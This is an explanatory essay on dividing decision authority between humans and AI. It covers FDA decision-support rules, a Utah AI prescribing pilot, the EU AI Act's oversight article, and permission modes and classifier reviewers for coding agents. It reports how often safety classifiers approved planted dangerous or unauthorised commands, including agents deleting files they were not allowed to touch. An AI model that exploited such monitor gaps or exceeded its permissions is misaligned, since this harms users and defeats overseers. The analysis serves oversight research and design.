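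- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition comes close to requiring that the doctor have real authority over the decision. A doctor who sees only "give drug A" can accept or refuse it, but has little basis for doing either. If the software also shows the relevant test results, the guideline it applied and any missing data, the doctor can check the reasoning. The condition is harder to meet for urgent decisions, because the doctor may have no time to read even a good explanation.

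The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

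This makes sense when there is only one good treatment option, because adding two bad ones would not give the clinician more authority. But the test is based on what the software lets a clinician review, and a busy clinician may not review any of it.

The first condition excludes some software no matter how much authority the doctor keeps. A program that sorts mammograms by risk is a device because it analyses images, even if a radiologist reads every scan. Its maker must follow the FDA's device rules, which may require evidence of how well the program performs.

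### Prescribing in Utah

An AI that prescribes without a clinician has nobody to review its recommendation, so it can't qualify as support for one. Utah is testing such an arrangement in a narrow area. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. It began on 5 October 2026. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and its authority grows in three stages:

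| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a prescription before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | No |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | No |

Nolla Health says this is a first in the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a treatment someone has already chosen. A first prescription also requires diagnosing the patient.

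The largest transfer of authority comes after patient 100. Until then, a physician must approve each prescription, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. After that, the AI prescribes and the physician finds out later, which is level 7. When review moves to weekly samples, the physician sees less, but the AI already has the authority to prescribe.

If the physician finds no serious errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit is about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician would recognise every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. A rare but severe reaction might not appear even among 500 patients.

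For a short list of creams, that may be acceptable, since a patient can usually stop using one that causes trouble. Meeting the same thresholds would be much weaker evidence for a drug that could do lasting harm after one dose. The stages as Becker's describes them also depend on the number of patients. A stricter rule would add a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage and an error rate at which the AI returns to the previous one, since a track record should be able to reduce a machine's authority as well as increase it.

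A staged pilot program doesn't shift authority from minute to minute, as adaptive automation does. Everyone can know in advance which stage applies, which avoids the confusion of frequent handovers. The program also produces evidence from real use that no applicant could supply beforehand.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers many sectors at once. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include some used for hiring, credit and medical care. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures should fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and must enable the overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

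- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that gives a reviewer a stop button but punishes the reviewer for every delay would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

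Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second confirmation is useful only if the person giving it doesn't simply trust the first.

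Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the EU's AI Act with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many people read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision process. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as giving the person the role of correcting a process that could run without them.

They also distinguish oversight by when it happens. A person may watch and intervene immediately, review decisions later to improve future ones, or set limits before the system acts. Emergency braking in a car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone could still adjust when it triggers, perhaps within a legal range. After its first stage, the Utah pilot relies on later review and the limit on which drugs the AI can prescribe. Whether later review is enough under a rule like Article 14 would depend on how much harm one uncorrected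 decision could do.

Under the Act, these oversight duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council supported postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. On that timetable, the duties do not yet bind providers. In aviation, Article 14 applies indirectly, because the EU must take its requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

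### The arrangements compared

The regulators differ most in what they allow to change the mode of cooperation. Nuclear designers specify the changes in the plant's design, while in the Utah pilot, who decides can change based on experience with earlier patients. Article 14 leaves the choice of mode largely open and mainly requires that people be able to intervene.

| | Who decides | Who can override | What changes the mode | What evidence the rules call for |
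|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear control rooms | Operators or automation, function by function | Usually the operators, through manual controls | An operator's order or a predefined plant condition | A documented allocation, task analysis and tests of the control room |
| European aviation AI | The user at level 1, increasingly the system at levels 2 and 3 | The user, except at level 3B | Fixed in advance at level 2A, adjustable during work at 2B | Trustworthiness, assurance of learning, human factors and risk reduction |
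| US clinical support software | The clinician | The clinician | Nothing during use, though a new function may make the software a device | A basis for each recommendation that the clinician can review |
| Utah acne pilot | A physician for 100 patients, then the AI | The physician beforehand for 100 patients, only afterwards from then on | The number of patients treated | Physician review of the first 500 patients, then weekly samples |
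| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A person or the system, depending on the use | The people assigned to oversight | Left to the provider and the user | A design that lets competent people understand, override and stop the system |

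## How authority is set for AI agents

If a language model only answers questions, nothing happens until a person acts on the answer. An AI agent also has tools for editing files, running commands and sending messages, so it can carry out the plan it proposes. Programmers have adopted agents fastest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions agents took through the company's public interface.

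Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to delete old test files. The agent finds the files and writes a deletion command. A setting determines whether it runs the command immediately or waits for the programmer's approval, and the programmer can usually change that setting at any time. A nuclear plant designer would have to justify the same choice to a regulator.

### Permission modes

Coding tools usually offer some version of four modes, which fit the ten-level scale roughly as follows:

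| Mode | If the user does nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | The agent reads files and proposes changes, but makes none | 4 |
| Ask before each action | The agent waits | 5 |
| Act within listed permissions | Listed actions go ahead, and the rest wait | 7 for listed actions, 5 for the rest |
| Act freely in an isolated environment | Every action goes ahead | 7 or higher, depending on what the agent reports |

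Users can normally interrupt the agent in any of these modes. This ability is weaker than the veto at level 6, because the agent doesn't pause for a set time before acting. It may delete the files before the programmer has read the command.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for ability and authority. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one setting that limits what the agent can do, such as only reading files or also editing them in a particular workspace, and another that determines whether it can request approval to go beyond those limits. An agent that never requests approval has full authority within its limits but can't act outside them. The limits reduce the damage from a mistake even if nobody is watching, but much useful work needs something outside them, such as network access.

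Written instructions are a weaker limit than built-in controls. Programmers often list rules in a text file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used software to compare the security rules in such files with the tool's controls. The software matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human checks suggested that this figure was too high. A permission setting can block a particular command, but it can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, though the agent may still follow it.

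### Autonomy as the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do:

| User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on demand |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
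| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs and switch it off |

The approver described by Feng and his co-authors has less authority than a person at level 5 of the older scale, whose consent is required for every action, because the agent completes most of its work without consent. They list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for this role.

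*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to measure agents, explains why it treats autonomy separately from capability. Capability is how well an agent performs on tests, while autonomy is how far it acts without the user. A user can therefore direct each step of a very capable agent or only observe a poor one. Test scores don't show which arrangement a company has chosen, so evaluators also need to measure how much the agent involves its user.

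### What a system can do and what it may do

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that helps keep online services running. It defines a system's authority by the most consequential thing the system does without a new human decision.

One AI system can be more capable than another but have less authority. For example, if a faulty release makes a payment service run out of memory, one system might trace the problem to the release but have permission only to read data. Another might be unable to identify the cause but have permission to restart the service, which temporarily relieves the symptoms. Gathering more evidence can make the first system's diagnosis more certain, but it doesn't give the system permission to undo the release.

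Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models, judging each by what it did in evaluations. Fourteen only gave advice. Six could choose what data to examine but could not change anything. Two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had been shown to improve outcomes in a controlled test in live operation. Zhao and colleagues argue that a system needs stronger safeguards before it gets more authority, and that a better model is not enough.

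The audit covers only published systems, so it may miss more powerful ones that companies run privately. It also leaves out general coding agents, many of which already change files and run commands every day.

### How programmers use the settings

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

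Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the numbers don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Many interruptions also had little to do with oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already received enough help. People who dislike the tool may also leave early, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

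The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On the public interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Anthropic's model made these classifications, and the company could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

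Newer figures suggest that approving individual actions has become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This fits the idea that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. But a programmer may reject a plan because of taste or a change of mind, so the figure doesn't show how many bad plans people catch.

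### Letting a classifier approve

Both companies now offer a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and began making it the default for new sessions on most plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
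2. For other actions, a classifier makes a quick judgment and is supposed to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

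The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.

The last step is adaptive automation, because the machine itself returns authority to the user. It does so after a series of risky proposals, rather than in response to signs of strain in the operator. The agent can also return a decision by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not have asked them at the right moments.

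OpenAI's auto-review system rarely returns a decision to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's boundary and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

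OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate in that the agent still needs approval to cross its boundary. But the user gives up much of their authority, deciding three of the 720 requests instead of all of them, as they would have under manual approval.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

The companies published error rates from their own tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of three products, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers gave the agents 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files, and compared each action with a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

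| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks, March | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases of agents going too far, April | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not applicable |
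| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, November | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex, November | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code, November | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Some of these samples are small. With 52 cases, the true rate behind Anthropic's 17% could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. If every blocked action went to the user for approval, about five in six would be harmless, and the user might soon get used to approving them.

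The August test also measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding a human reviewer alongside the classifier would barely have helped in this test, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

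Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

The later outside test gave much worse results, mainly because it tested something harder. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The agent was allowed to delete only that user's files, but this limit wasn't in the request. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved many of them too.

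Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions:

| | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the classifiers' answers can vary between runs. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action. Using a stronger model as the classifier, without the extra sentence, did not reliably help.

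Anthropic had noticed a related problem in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Both findings suggest that a clear statement of what the agent may change helps more than another round of approvals. Writing one takes some effort, as defining a strategy did for the French air traffic controllers, but the user only has to do it once per job. But the sentences in the experiment came from the answer key, and real users may not think of every limit in advance, so an agent that is about to delete something could ask whose files it may change.

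### Who has the last word

Developers also write general rules for how their models should treat human authority. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a 37-page draft in September to guide its models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

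OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

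OpenAI's October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of what someone wants, but models also need judgment when instructions don't settle what to do. For example, if a user asks a model to delete old files, deleting a colleague's files would fit the wording but probably not what the user wanted.

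Neither company's rules give the user unlimited authority. An OpenAI user can't overrule the company's boundaries, whereas the captain Billings described could overrule almost anyone during a flight. An employer may also set limits. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the permission mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Promising that humans will keep control therefore doesn't settle which humans will have it, and the person watching the agent may have less authority than the company that made it.

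These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will behave that way. In *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the values it intends for its models, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. For actions that could do serious damage, a written rule therefore needs to be backed by a permission setting or an isolated environment, which still works if the model misunderstands or ignores the rule.
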